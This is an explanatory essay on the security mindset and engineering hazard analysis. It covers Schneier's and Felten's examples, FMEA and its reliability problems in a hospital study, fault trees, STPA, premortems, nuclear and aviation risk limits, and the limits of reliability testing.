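# The security mindset in engineering: finding the worst plausible failure and fixing it first

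## What the security mindset is

The security mindset is the habit of asking how a system can fail, or how someone could make it fail, and then designing the system so that those failures do little harm. The term comes from computer security, where designers must plan for people who are trying to break what they build. The habit is older than the term, and engineers who design elevators, bridges and aircraft also use it to guard against worn parts, bad weather and their own mistakes.

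The best-known account is *The Security Mindset* (2008), a short essay by the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier. Schneier describes opening a toy ant farm with a friend and finding a card for the buyer to fill in with an address so that the company could mail the ants. The friend was surprised that ants could come by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone whose address was on the card. When he learned about SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that owners paint on their valuables to prove ownership, he thought of painting it on somebody else's valuables and then calling the police.

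Schneier writes that good engineers think about how to make things work, while the security mindset involves "thinking about how things can be made to fail". The card and the liquid in his examples both work as intended, and the weakness in each case is an unstated assumption. With the card, the assumption is that whoever orders the ants will also receive them.

Within hours, readers of the essay objected that good engineers think about failure all the time, and the history of structural engineering largely supports this objection. Another reader refined the essay's claim, probably correctly, by suggesting that engineers mostly study failures nobody causes on purpose, such as a flood softening the soil under a building, while security specialists study failures that somebody arranges.

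An unexpected tube of ants does little harm. The Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten took up that point within the week in *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*. Felten calls a failure harmless when an adversary can cause an odd result that does no direct damage. People with the security mindset dislike these failures anyway, because a clever adversary can sometimes combine several of them into something dangerous.

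Felten's example was email. Companies that send automatic messages, such as an airline's notice of a delay, often want no replies. Some used a return address at donotreply.com, assuming replies would go nowhere, but they went to Chet Faliszek, who had bought the domain as a lark in 2000. The security blog Shostack + Friends (2008), drawing on Brian Krebs's reporting for the *Washington Post*, reported that he received mail that included messages meant for Capital One and Merrill Lynch, a bank's network diagrams and vulnerability data, and messages involving the Department of Homeland Security. Some of the mail came from customers who had pressed reply. Mail servers also bounced misaddressed messages back to the supposed sender, sometimes with the original text attached, and Felten says the contents included bank statements and details of military bases in Iraq.

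The senders must have known that they did not control the domain, so Felten infers that they had dismissed anything sent there as harmless. They could have avoided the trouble by thinking hard about what might arrive at that address, or by deciding that no good would come of using it and choosing another. Felten says the second method always protects the sender, while the first works only if the sender is clever enough. "Always" is a bit strong as general advice, since removing every oddity from a large system takes time that designers could spend on worse problems. But here the fix took no extra work, because RFC 2606, an internet standards document from 1999, had already set aside domain names that nobody can register.

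### Accidents and attacks

Engineers usually use "safety" for protection against accidents, such as a part wearing out, a storm or an operator pressing the wrong button, and "security" for protection against intentional harm. In *What Is Security Engineering?*, the British computer scientist Ross Anderson (2020) includes both in the field's aim, which is to build systems that stay dependable "in the face of malice, error, or mischance". In his view, ordinary systems engineering deals with error and mischance, but malice also calls for adversarial thinking, which security engineers learn much as chess players do, by studying attacks that worked.

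The same question applies in both cases: what state could this system get into that would hurt someone? But the likelihood has to be judged differently when someone might cause the failure on purpose. One of Felten's readers gave the example of file formats that mark the start and end of an attachment with the same random string of 32 bytes. If that string also appeared inside the attachment, the program reading the file would stop in the wrong place. The reader put the odds of this happening by chance at 1 in 2<sup>192</sup>. But if the program builds its "random" string from the machine's identifier and the time of day, someone who knows both can predict the string and plant it in the file. The odds of failure may then be 1 in 100 or higher.

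Leveson (2020), in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, argues for a single definition covering both safety and security, because people make definitions and should choose the ones that help solve the problem. She also insists that neither is the same as reliability, which means doing a specified job every time. A heater that cuts out in every draught is unreliable but fairly safe, while one that carries out a dangerous instruction every time is perfectly reliable.

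Digital controls have made it harder to treat accidents and attacks separately. *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe* (StJohn-Green and Wetherill, 2019) starts from the first reported cyber-attack on an industrial safety system, the equipment meant to shut a plant down when something goes wrong. An argument that the plant is safe because this equipment will work fails if an intruder can reprogram it. Anderson notes that regulators are much more likely to order the recall of an unsafe medical device if it can also be hacked, because the public tolerates less risk once hostile action is possible.

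### The basic vocabulary, on a gas heater

A gas heater illustrates most of the ideas that engineers use. In an older design, a small pilot flame burns all the time and lights the main burner when the room gets cold. If a gust blows the pilot out and the gas keeps flowing, the room fills with unburned gas. Engineers call this a hazard, which is a state of the system that can lead to serious harm. An explosion also requires a spark, so it may never happen. Designers focus on preventing the gas buildup because they can control the gas valve but not every light switch in the house that might make a spark.

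The usual defence is a thermocouple, a junction of two metals that produces a small electric current when hot. Its tip sits in the pilot flame, and the current feeds an electromagnet that holds the gas valve open against a spring. When the flame goes out, the tip cools, the current stops and the spring shuts the valve. A snapped wire or a worn-out thermocouple has the same effect. Engineers call this arrangement fail-safe because these failures shut off the gas, which puts the heater into a safe state, a condition it can stay in without harming anyone.

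One valve is still a single point of failure, meaning a part whose failure alone causes the harm. If grit jams the valve open, the spring can't close it. A second valve further along the same pipe adds redundancy, since either valve can stop the gas. If each valve fails to close once in 1,000 attempts and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million attempts. But if grit from the pipe tends to jam both, the true figure may be much nearer to one in 1,000. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it is the usual reason redundancy gives less protection than expected.

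The valve and the pipe also need a safety margin, which is strength beyond what the expected load requires. If the gas normally arrives at a pressure of 20 millibars and the valve can withstand 60, the factor of safety is 60 divided by 20, or 3. The spare strength covers errors in the designer's figures and a faulty regulator that lets the pressure double.

If the heater is connected to the internet and software controls both valves, the one-in-a-million figure no longer means much, because an intruder who can open one valve can open the other. Turning the gas off is a good response to a dead pilot flame, but in a hard frost an attacker might do it to harm the household. Even without an attacker, turning the gas off is safe only as long as the people in the house can do without heat.

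### The practice in five steps

The habit becomes engineering when it follows a procedure. Different industries divide up the work differently, but it comes down to five steps.

1. Search for failures. A systematic search of this kind is a hazard analysis. The heater's designers might take each part in turn and ask what follows if it sticks, leaks or breaks. They might also begin with the explosion and work backwards to everything that could lead to it.
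2. Decide which failures to design for. A falling tree could tear the heater off the wall, and no manufacturer designs for that. The target is the worst plausible failure: the most harmful one that a designer cannot responsibly dismiss as too unlikely.
3. Change the design. The thermocouple and the second valve belong here. A label telling the owner to check the pilot flame is a much weaker change, because it works only if somebody reads it and remembers.
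4. Check the assumptions on which the design rests. Anderson describes British hospitals that shut down their networks in May 2017 to contain the WannaCry malware, and then found that they had to close their emergency departments. X-ray images no longer went to the operating theatre in an envelope; they travelled through a server in a distant town. The hospitals had standby generators and no standby network. Their planners had prepared for the loss of electricity, and the machinery had meanwhile come to depend on something else.
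5. Learn from what still goes wrong. That includes near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as a smell of gas that somebody noticed in time. Civil engineers, Anderson remarks, learn far more from one fallen bridge than from a hundred standing ones.

The second and third steps separate the mindset from general gloom. In *Worst-Case Thinking* (2010), Schneier criticizes people who imagine the worst possible outcome and then act as if it were certain. He argues that they look at only half of the cost-benefit calculation and end up afraid and unable to act. A list of imagined disasters has the same defect if nobody ranks the entries or changes anything as a result.

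Spending more does not prove that a design is better. According to Anderson, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States spent billions on passenger screening that was fairly ineffective, while about $100 million for reinforcing cockpit doors removed most of the risk. The doors blocked the access to the controls that the hijackers had relied on. Meanwhile, screeners confiscated tons of harmless belongings every month and missed more than half of the real weapons.

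### Whether people can learn it

Schneier thought it was far harder to teach people to notice weaknesses than to teach them cryptography or safecracking. His essay nonetheless praised CSE 484, an undergraduate course at the University of Washington in which Tadayoshi Kohno had students publish security reviews of everyday things. One student wrote about a car dealership that handed over her car when she gave only her last name. She worked out how a thief could exploit a service that would have pleased most customers.

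Kohno later added fiction to the course. In *Science Fiction Prototyping and Security Education*, Kohno and Johnson (2011) describe how groups of up to three students chose an emerging technology, outlined a story about it set in the near future and wrote up what they had learned. As part of their planning, the students considered the worst thing that could go wrong. The exercise was meant to catch problems that a purely technical analysis misses, including those that a defence itself can cause. Tattooing a password on a patient with a wireless implant keeps the password available, but it may also remind the patient of the concentration camps. Kohno and Johnson judged the exercise a success based on student comments and their own impressions, which are weak evidence. The University of Washington's *Computer Security & Privacy Educational Resources and Modules* still offers both kinds of assignment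 to other teachers, and its instructors sometimes set the security review twice in one term, with a different technology the second time.

*Can the Security Mindset Make Students Better Testers?* (Hooshangi, Weiss and Cappos, 2015) describes a class of 75 at New York University in which each student wrote a program to control who could read or change a file, then wrote attacks on everyone else's programs. The researchers ran 325 usable attacks against 61 working defences, a total of 19,825 trials. Students who built good defences also tended to write good attacks, but good attackers did not reliably build good defences. One of the more productive attacks opened several files at once, which worked because many of the programs assumed that only one would be open. The experiment cannot show that practice in defence causes skill in attack, but it fits the view of the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky,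 as LessWrong summarises it, that spotting flaws is not enough to build a secure system.

People seem to have some of the security mindset before they are taught it. Jensen, Berland and Chatterjee (2025), in *Do CS Undergraduates Show Evidence of a Security Mindset without Formal Coursework?*, asked 15 computer science students to think aloud while they protected a simple adventure game against cheats. Only two had taken a security-related course, yet 13 identified possible attacks. Their defences were patchy. Three students disguised the game's saved passcodes with ciphers that shift each letter along the alphabet, which are easy to break. Another decided that there were "no crazy people" who would overload the program, and moved on. The researchers had also told everyone at the outset that players would try to cheat, so the students didn't have to notice that threat unprompted, whereas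 Schneier's doubt was about people whom nobody has warned.

For *The security mindset* (2023), Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues interviewed 21 cybersecurity professionals who strongly identified with the term. The researchers distinguish monitoring for anything odd, investigating whether it conceals a flaw, and evaluating whether the flaw matters in context. These abilities develop in different ways, so a course could improve one without improving the others, which may be part of why the argument over teaching the mindset has been so hard to settle. Since the researchers recruited only people who already claimed the mindset, they could not compare it with other ways of working. Most of the professionals spoke well of it, but they also described strain on their mental health, friction at work and damage to personal relationships. One of Schneier's readers made a similar complaint in 2008,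 saying that people who do not think this way sometimes objected to the analysis, because only a criminal would think like that, instead of objecting to the poor security.

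## How engineers look for the ways a system can fail

Engineers have devised many procedures that make people think about failure even if they do not do so naturally. Four of them cover most of the range. Failure mode and effects analysis starts from the parts of a system and works up to the harm they could cause, while fault tree analysis starts from the harm and works down to its possible causes. A newer method, STPA, examines the commands that people and computers give to machinery. In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why.

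A simple boiler shows how the first two methods differ. A control turns off the burner when the water is hot enough. If the control fails and the burner keeps running, the pressure rises until a relief valve opens and steam escapes through an outlet pipe. The boiler bursts if the control fails while the valve is stuck shut or the outlet is blocked.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

The aerospace and car industries have used this method widely, and hospitals began to borrow it in the early 1990s. A team needs a drawing of the system, or a flowchart if it is studying a process, and members who between them know how all of it works. They go through it part by part and write down how each part can fail, why it might and what would follow. For the boiler, the worksheet might begin like this:

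| Part | Failure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Leaves the burner on | Pressure rises, the relief valve opens and steam escapes |
| Relief valve | Sticks shut | None until the control fails |
| Outlet pipe | Clogs with debris | None until the control fails |

The team then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and detectability. A 10 for detectability means that nobody is likely to notice the failure in time. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number, and usually recommends changes for the failures with the highest numbers. The result is a ranked list of failures with a suggested remedy for each.

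The burst does not appear in any row of the boiler's worksheet, because each row covers the failure of only one part. A careful team will notice the words "until the control fails" and follow them up. But a machine with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts, and no team will check them all.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) explain in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* that the multiplication is also unsound. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. A failure that scores 3 for severity, 8 for probability and 8 for detectability gets a risk priority number of 192, as does one that scores 8, 3 and 8. If both turn out to be one point more severe, the first rises to 256 and the second only to 216, so the milder failure ranks higher. A team looking for the worst plausible failure would do better to sort by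 severity first.

### Two hospital teams and one process

If the method works well, two competent teams should get similar results from the same system. Shebl tested this in a thesis, *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (2010). Two teams from the same English hospital trust separately analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two intravenous antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team had seven members, including at least one senior doctor, a nurse and a pharmacist, and met four times for 90 minutes. The facilitators gave both teams the same instructions and told them where the process began and ended.

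The teams drew similar flowcharts and each listed 50 failures, but only 17 were on both lists. Each team therefore found about a third of the failures the other listed, which is poor agreement for a method that hospitals use to decide what to fix. That is a fairer measure than the 17 percent Shebl reports, which divides the shared failures by the 100 entries on the two lists together.

The scores also differed. For the 17 shared failures, one team's risk priority numbers added up to 1,165 and the other's to 4,518. The first team scored running out of the drug at 16, while the second scored it at 210. The two lists of the five most urgent failures had no failures in common. If the hospital had decided to act on every failure that scored 200 or more, the first team's analysis would have led to no changes.

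A method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake gives a rough idea of how many failures both teams missed. Biologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and see how many fish in a second catch carry marks. The same arithmetic gives 50 × 50 ÷ 17, or about 147 failures, of which the two teams together had found 83. This assumes that all failures are equally easy to find. Some are surely harder, so the true total is probably higher.

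Neither team listed omitted doses, a quite ordinary failure, although both listed doses given at the wrong time. Shebl and colleagues compared the lists with the hospitals' own incident reports from 2006 to 2009 and found 22 relevant incidents. Seven of them involved omitted doses, more than any other kind. Twenty-two reports are too few to establish much about how often things go wrong, especially as staff do not report everything, but they show that omitted doses were a known problem.

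Two teams are a small sample, and their circumstances partly excuse their results. Nobody on either team had used the method before. One team included a laboratory manager and the other had four pharmacists, and their flowcharts reflected this. Each team also had only six hours, whereas *A practical guide to Failure Mode and Effects Analysis in health care* (Ashley, Armitage and Neary, 2010) advises 10 to 15 hours of meetings for a first analysis of a narrow topic. Time does seem to matter. *A group‐based hands‐on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis* describes a radiotherapy course in which groups with little time for discussion mostly listed the common failures they knew from routine work. More hours would probably have made the hospital teams' lists longer, though not necessarily more alike.

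The flowcharts did much better in the test than the scores. Shebl spent two weeks following pharmacists on the wards and found that both teams' flowcharts had the main steps right. Such a flowchart is of some use in a hospital, where the doctor who prescribes a drug may know little about what happens in the laboratory.

### Fault tree analysis

A fault tree begins with one accident. The analyst asks what could directly cause it, then what could cause each of those events, and keeps going until the events are simple enough that their probabilities can be estimated. An "and" gate joins events that must all happen, and an "or" gate joins events when any one of them is enough. In the boiler's tree, the burst sits above an "and" gate because it happens only if the control fails and the pressure cannot escape. The second of these events sits above an "or" gate, because either a stuck valve or a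 blocked outlet will keep the steam in.

Suppose that the control fails 0.01 times a year, or once a century on average. The chance that the valve is stuck at that moment is 0.005, and the chance that the outlet is blocked is also 0.005. The analyst adds at the "or" gate and multiplies at the "and" gate:

- Pressure cannot escape: 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.01
- Boiler bursts: 0.01 a year × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, or about 1 in 10,000

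The tree also shows where an improvement would help most. Halving the control's failure rate halves the risk of a burst, because a burst can happen only if the control fails. Halving the chance that the valve sticks cuts the risk by only a quarter.

The addition is slightly inexact because it counts twice the rare case in which the valve is stuck and the outlet is also blocked. The error here is a quarter of one percent, but it can be much larger in the huge models that nuclear engineers use. These engineers usually calculate from cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause an accident, and *Can We Trust PSA?* reports that this technique gives wrong results in a significant proportion of cases.

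For the boiler, the other assumptions matter far more than the arithmetic. The valve's 0.005 is the chance that it is stuck at any given moment, so it depends on how often somebody checks. If the valve sticks once a century and an inspector tests it every year, it stays stuck for about half a year on average before the test finds it, which gives 0.005. If the inspector comes every ten years, the figure is about 0.05 and the boiler's risk rises to roughly 1 in 1,800 a year.

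Multiplying the probabilities at the "and" gate also treats the failures as independent, which leaves out common causes such as the grit that could jam both of the gas heater's valves. If limescale fouled both the boiler's control and its relief valve, so that the valve was stuck in one of every ten control failures, the risk would be about 1 in 900. The calculation also leaves out deliberate attempts to burst the boiler, so designers who expect an attacker use a threat model as well.

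Finally, the sum gives the total risk of a burst only if the tree is complete. This tree has no branch for a tank that rusts until it bursts at normal pressure, or for an owner who gets tired of a dripping relief valve and replaces it with a plug. The 1 in 10,000 figure leaves out such routes, so the total risk is higher.

According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which discouraged the agency from calculating risks until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the meantime, it relied on failure mode and effects analysis and other methods that did not use probabilities. The early figure may well have been wrong, but that was a reason to improve the estimate. The nuclear industry adopted risk calculation sooner, after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The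 American nuclear regulator then published the *Fault Tree Handbook* of Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), which became the leading technical guide to the method.

A tidy diagram can also make it harder to notice what is missing. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*, found that people were quite insensitive to what a fault tree left out. People also judged a branch to be more important when the researchers drew the same content as two branches.

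*Managing Overconfidence*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a later experiment in which Dubé-Rioux and Russo removed six of the twelve causes from one branch of a tree and asked hospitality managers to estimate probabilities. The probability of the six missing causes should have moved to "all other", but very little of it did. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested several explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* and found that the main problem was availability, meaning that people underrate causes that do not come to mind. Engineers building their own tree may do better than managers looking at somebody else's, though the hospital teams wrote their own lists and still missed the omitted doses.

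### STPA and accidents in which nothing breaks

The worksheet and the tree work best when accidents begin with something breaking. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, partly because many accidents in computer-controlled systems do not begin that way. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) describes a spacecraft whose computer wrongly registers a landing and disables the thrusters while the craft is still in the air, even though the software is working exactly as designed.

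A system can fail even when every part works. Investigators thought NASA most likely lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 because the landing legs jolted as they unfolded, the touchdown sensors picked up the jolt, and the software shut off the engines too early. In that scenario, the legs, sensors and software were all in working order, so a worksheet that checks one part at a time could easily miss the problem.

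STPA therefore treats safety as a control problem. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out the four steps of the analysis for people starting on a real project. Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* illustrates the steps with a chemical reactor. A toxic catalyst flows into the reactor, the reaction produces heat and pressure, and water and a condenser cool it.

The team first names the losses it wants to prevent, such as deaths from exposure to the chemical, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a release. It then draws the control structure, showing who or what gives commands, what those commands change and what information comes back. In a reactor, an operator might instruct a computer, which opens and closes the valves and receives readings from the plant.

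The third step goes through the commands one at a time. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four ways in which a command can be hazardous, and it is easy to find an example of each in the reactor:

- The controller fails to give a command that safety requires. The computer leaves the water valve closed while catalyst is flowing.
- The controller gives an unsafe command. The computer opens the catalyst valve when there is no water.
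- The command comes too early or too late. The water starts after the reactor has already overheated.
- The controller stops too soon or continues too long. The computer shuts off the water before the reaction has died down.

In the fourth step, the team asks how each of these could happen. For example, the computer may have a record of sending the command to open the water valve but no way to check that water is flowing. The team can then require that the catalyst valve stay shut until a flow meter detects water. Besides equipment faults, *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists human confusion, flawed assumptions and missing requirements among the causes this step can uncover.

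STPA also has gaps. It produces no probabilities, so a team that has listed 200 unsafe commands needs another way to decide where to start. It also covers only the controllers in the diagram. If a maintenance contractor can open the catalyst valve by hand but isn't in the diagram, the analysis will not include what the contractor might do. For a tank that is rusting through, an engineer who understands corrosion is probably more useful than a diagram of commands.

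It is hard to say how much more STPA finds than the older methods. The *STPA Primer*, an introduction to the method, notes that many academic papers have evaluated it. The simplest comparison has one team use STPA and another use failure mode and effects analysis, but differences between their lists may have little to do with the methods. In the hospital experiment, two teams using the same method disagreed about two-thirds of their entries. Having one team use both methods does not solve the problem, because the team will remember what it found the first time. A convincing test would need several teams for each method and a record of what later went wrong to check their lists against. The spacecraft example is a better reason to use STPA, because it shows a kind of accident that the older methods can easily overlook.

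### The premortem

The psychologist Gary Klein's *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) describes a method that takes about an hour and needs no diagram. Once the team knows the plan, the leader asks everyone to imagine that the project has failed spectacularly. Each person spends a few minutes privately writing down reasons for the failure. They take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the group has recorded them all. The manager then uses the list to strengthen the plan.

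Klein's examples suggest that the main benefit of a premortem is getting people to say what they already know. One team was preparing software to help military planners run air campaigns. In the premortem, a member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting explained that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. It turned out that the developers had already written a much faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. A premortem can't reveal a problem that nobody in the room knows about, and because it has no worksheet or tree, the team may leave whole areas of the plan unexamined.

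The method's most quoted statistic measures how many reasons people gave for an event, not whether those reasons were correct. Klein cites a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington as evidence that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Collins points out in *The premortem* that people in the study gave about 30 percent more reasons, but the researchers did not assess the quality of those reasons. A longer list may well help a team even so.

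Later experiments mostly measured confidence. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), whose work Collins summarises, asked 178 students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an outbreak of H1N1 flu. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, also found a drop in confidence among 53 students who considered a plan to change email passwords urgently. In a second experiment with 43 students, those who did the exercise alone lost about as much confidence as those who did it in groups. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were already too confident, and it does not show that they found the right problems.

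The most useful test of the premortem for engineers is by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016), which Collins also summarises. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to fit a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real project, so the researchers knew which problems had surprised its managers. A panel of experts rated the results. Teams that held a premortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed, and they were better at finding the problems that had surprised the managers. This is fairly good evidence that a premortem beats brainstorming, but the study did not compare premortems with fault trees or any other systematic search.

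Finding a problem does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people, who predicted sports results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem made them less overconfident, but it also made them more likely to blame an imagined failure on luck or the weather rather than on their own skill or effort. They did no more than other participants to improve their results. They worked alone on small personal tasks, so a project team whose manager has to revise the plan might behave differently. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (2023), ten teams produced an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to deal with them, so teams can at least propose remedies.

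### How far to trust a finished analysis

A finished analysis is good evidence that a team considered the failures on its list, and it lets other people check the work. A reviewer can look at the boiler's tree, for example, and ask who tests the relief valve. But the analysis is poor evidence that no other serious failures exist, because a reader can't tell whether a failure is missing because it cannot happen or because nobody thought of it.

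Teams can make the list longer with little effort. If the hospital trust had merged its two teams' work, it would have had 83 failures to consider instead of 50. Reading the incident reports would have added omitted doses, and Shebl and colleagues conclude that teams are likely to need sources of information beyond their own knowledge and experience. A second method also helps, since a fault tree can catch combinations of failures that a part-by-part worksheet leaves out. Engineers also have to revisit the analysis when the system changes. The boiler's 1 in 10,000 figure no longer holds once the owner cancels the yearly inspection, even if the boiler itself hasn't been altered.

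## Deciding which failures are plausible enough to design for

A good hazard analysis lists more failures than engineers can design for, so they have to choose which ones to address and accept the risk of the rest. Nuclear engineers set the limit at the worst accident they found believable. Aviation regulators require a failure to be less likely the more harm it would cause, and they also forbid designs in which any single failure, however unlikely, could cause a catastrophe.

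### The maximum credible accident

The nuclear rule dates from a time when nobody had much experience with reactors. A committee formed in 1947 and chaired by the physicist Edward Teller judged the safety of new reactor designs for the US Atomic Energy Commission. In a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency's successor, Teller recalls that trial and error was out of the question and that the trials "had to be on paper". The committee asked each designer to imagine the worst "plausible mishap" and show that the reactor could prevent it or limit the damage. Engineers soon called this mishap the maximum credible accident.

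The NRC defines the maximum credible accident as the one that would expose the surrounding public to at least as much radiation as any other accident that seems credible during the plant's lifetime. Analysts generally assumed that much of the reactor core had melted and released radioactive material into the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, but that the containment held and leaked only as much as its design allowed. These assumptions were very pessimistic about the core and rather optimistic about the containment. An accident that melted the core and also broke the containment would be far worse, but it was not treated as credible.

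The phrase was common in the industry until the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, according to Mounfield, who wrote about the siting of nuclear plants. Regulators also came to use the term "design-basis accident" for any accident that a plant must withstand. Naming specific accidents lets a designer and a regulator check a reactor against them without agreeing on how likely they are. But they still have to agree on which accidents are credible, and the rule includes no method for deciding that.

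The British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer found this arbitrary. In 1967, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, he proposed that engineers consider a range of accidents, each with a probability and a consequence. He drew a curve that limited the release of radioactive iodine according to the accident's probability, so that a large release was acceptable only if it was very unlikely. The curve removes the sharp line between credible and incredible accidents, but it requires someone to estimate the probability of accidents that have never happened.

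### The rule for airliners

Airliner systems have had a limit of this kind for decades. Section 25.1309 of the US aviation regulations covers most of an airliner's equipment, though not the strength of its wings and fuselage. The Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains how to comply. European regulators use the same classes and limits.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
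|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | About 1 in 1 billion |

"About" gives manufacturers some room. For the two most severe classes, the FAA may accept a calculated probability up to three times the limit.

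A single failure must also never cause a catastrophe. Designers have to assume that any one part will fail during a flight, "regardless of its probability", so a manufacturer can't justify relying on a critical bolt by calculating that it would break once in ten billion hours. The FAA treats several failures as one if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent. By that standard, the gas heater's two valves would count as a single part if grit could jam both. However, the FAA will disregard a failure if its physics is so implausible that the agency never expects to see it happen.

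Each requirement makes up for a weakness in the other. An estimate of one in ten billion may be badly wrong, and the ban on single failures protects passengers if it is. The ban alone would permit a design in which two unreliable parts back each other up, but the probability limit rules that out.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from rough arithmetic British regulators did for Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that the airplane's systems caused a tenth of them. Concorde's systems should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard to check that total was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an airplane had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982.

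If 1,000 airplanes each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet flies 90 million hours. A type of catastrophic failure with a probability exactly at the limit has about a 9 percent chance of happening in that time, which fits the FAA's description of a failure that nobody expects in the life of the whole fleet. But the assumed hundred types of failure, each at the limit, would together cause about nine crashes on average. The limit is tolerable only if most of them are much rarer than it allows, or if there are far fewer than a hundred.

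The FAA defends its numbers on the grounds that airplanes designed this way have had an acceptable safety record. That record is good evidence for the method as a whole but weaker evidence for the figure of one in a billion, because the ban on single failures may account for most of the safety.

### Failures that nobody notices

A backup valve that has jammed shut looks just like a working one until somebody needs it. Engineers call this a latent failure. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which revised section 25.1309, acknowledged that the existing rules allowed the agency to certify an airplane on which a latent failure and one more failure would together be catastrophic. The agency said that weak standards for latent failures had contributed to some accidents and incidents.

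Manufacturers must now eliminate significant hidden failures where practical, and otherwise keep the time they can go unnoticed to a minimum. They are exempt if the system would meet the limits for hazardous and catastrophic failures even with the hidden failure already present. The FAA added stricter conditions for any pair of failures that would be catastrophic together, if either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that further protection is impractical and that the design meets two limits:

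- Once a hidden failure is present, the chance of catastrophe is no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour.
- The hidden failures that could combine with any one active failure have a total probability of no more than 1 in 1,000.

A limit on the final figure was not enough because it allowed two kinds of design that the new limits reject. In the first, for example, the backup might have a 1 in 10 chance of being broken while the main part fails once in 100 million hours. Multiplying the two gives one in a billion, which satisfies the table, but a tenth of the fleet is flying without a backup at any given moment. In the second, the backup might be broken only one time in a million while the main part fails every 1,000 hours. The product is again one in a billion, but an airplane with a broken backup would probably crash within months.

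The revision also requires manufacturers to write the necessary inspections into the airplane's mandatory maintenance limits. As with the boiler's relief valve, the calculation holds only if someone does the inspections. In 2010, an advisory group recommended consistent rules on hidden failures. European regulators adopted them in January 2020, and the FAA followed more than four years later.

### Why testing cannot confirm one in a billion

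The obvious way to check a failure rate is to run the equipment and count the failures. If a machine fails at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e<sup>−rn</sup>. After a clean run of n hours, the 95 percent upper bound on r is the rate at which such a run would have had only a 5 percent chance of happening:

- e<sup>−rn</sup> = 0.05
- r = ln 20 ÷ n, or about 3 ÷ n

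To bring that bound down to one in a billion, n has to be about 3 billion hours. That would take about 340,000 years on one machine, or 340 years on a thousand machines running in parallel.

For pumps and switches, engineers get around this by multiplying the failure probabilities of redundant parts. If a hundred pumps each run for 3,000 hours (about four months) without failing, that supports a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 per hour. If an airplane has two such pumps and they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. The test doesn't show that the pumps fail independently, so the 1 in 10 billion figure depends on that assumption.

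Multiplying is much harder to justify for software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) start from the fact that software doesn't wear out. Its faults are design mistakes present from the start, and it fails when an input happens to reach one. They considered a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. At that rate, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

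They then looked at two shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98 percent after the first bug was fixed to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. But each successive bug causes failures less often, and finding the 23rd alone would take hundreds of thousands of years.

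The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. Suppose each version runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the system fails about once in 93 million hours. Without independence, the chance of failure could be as high as about 1 in 100 per hour. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, presumably because programmers tend to get the same difficult cases wrong.

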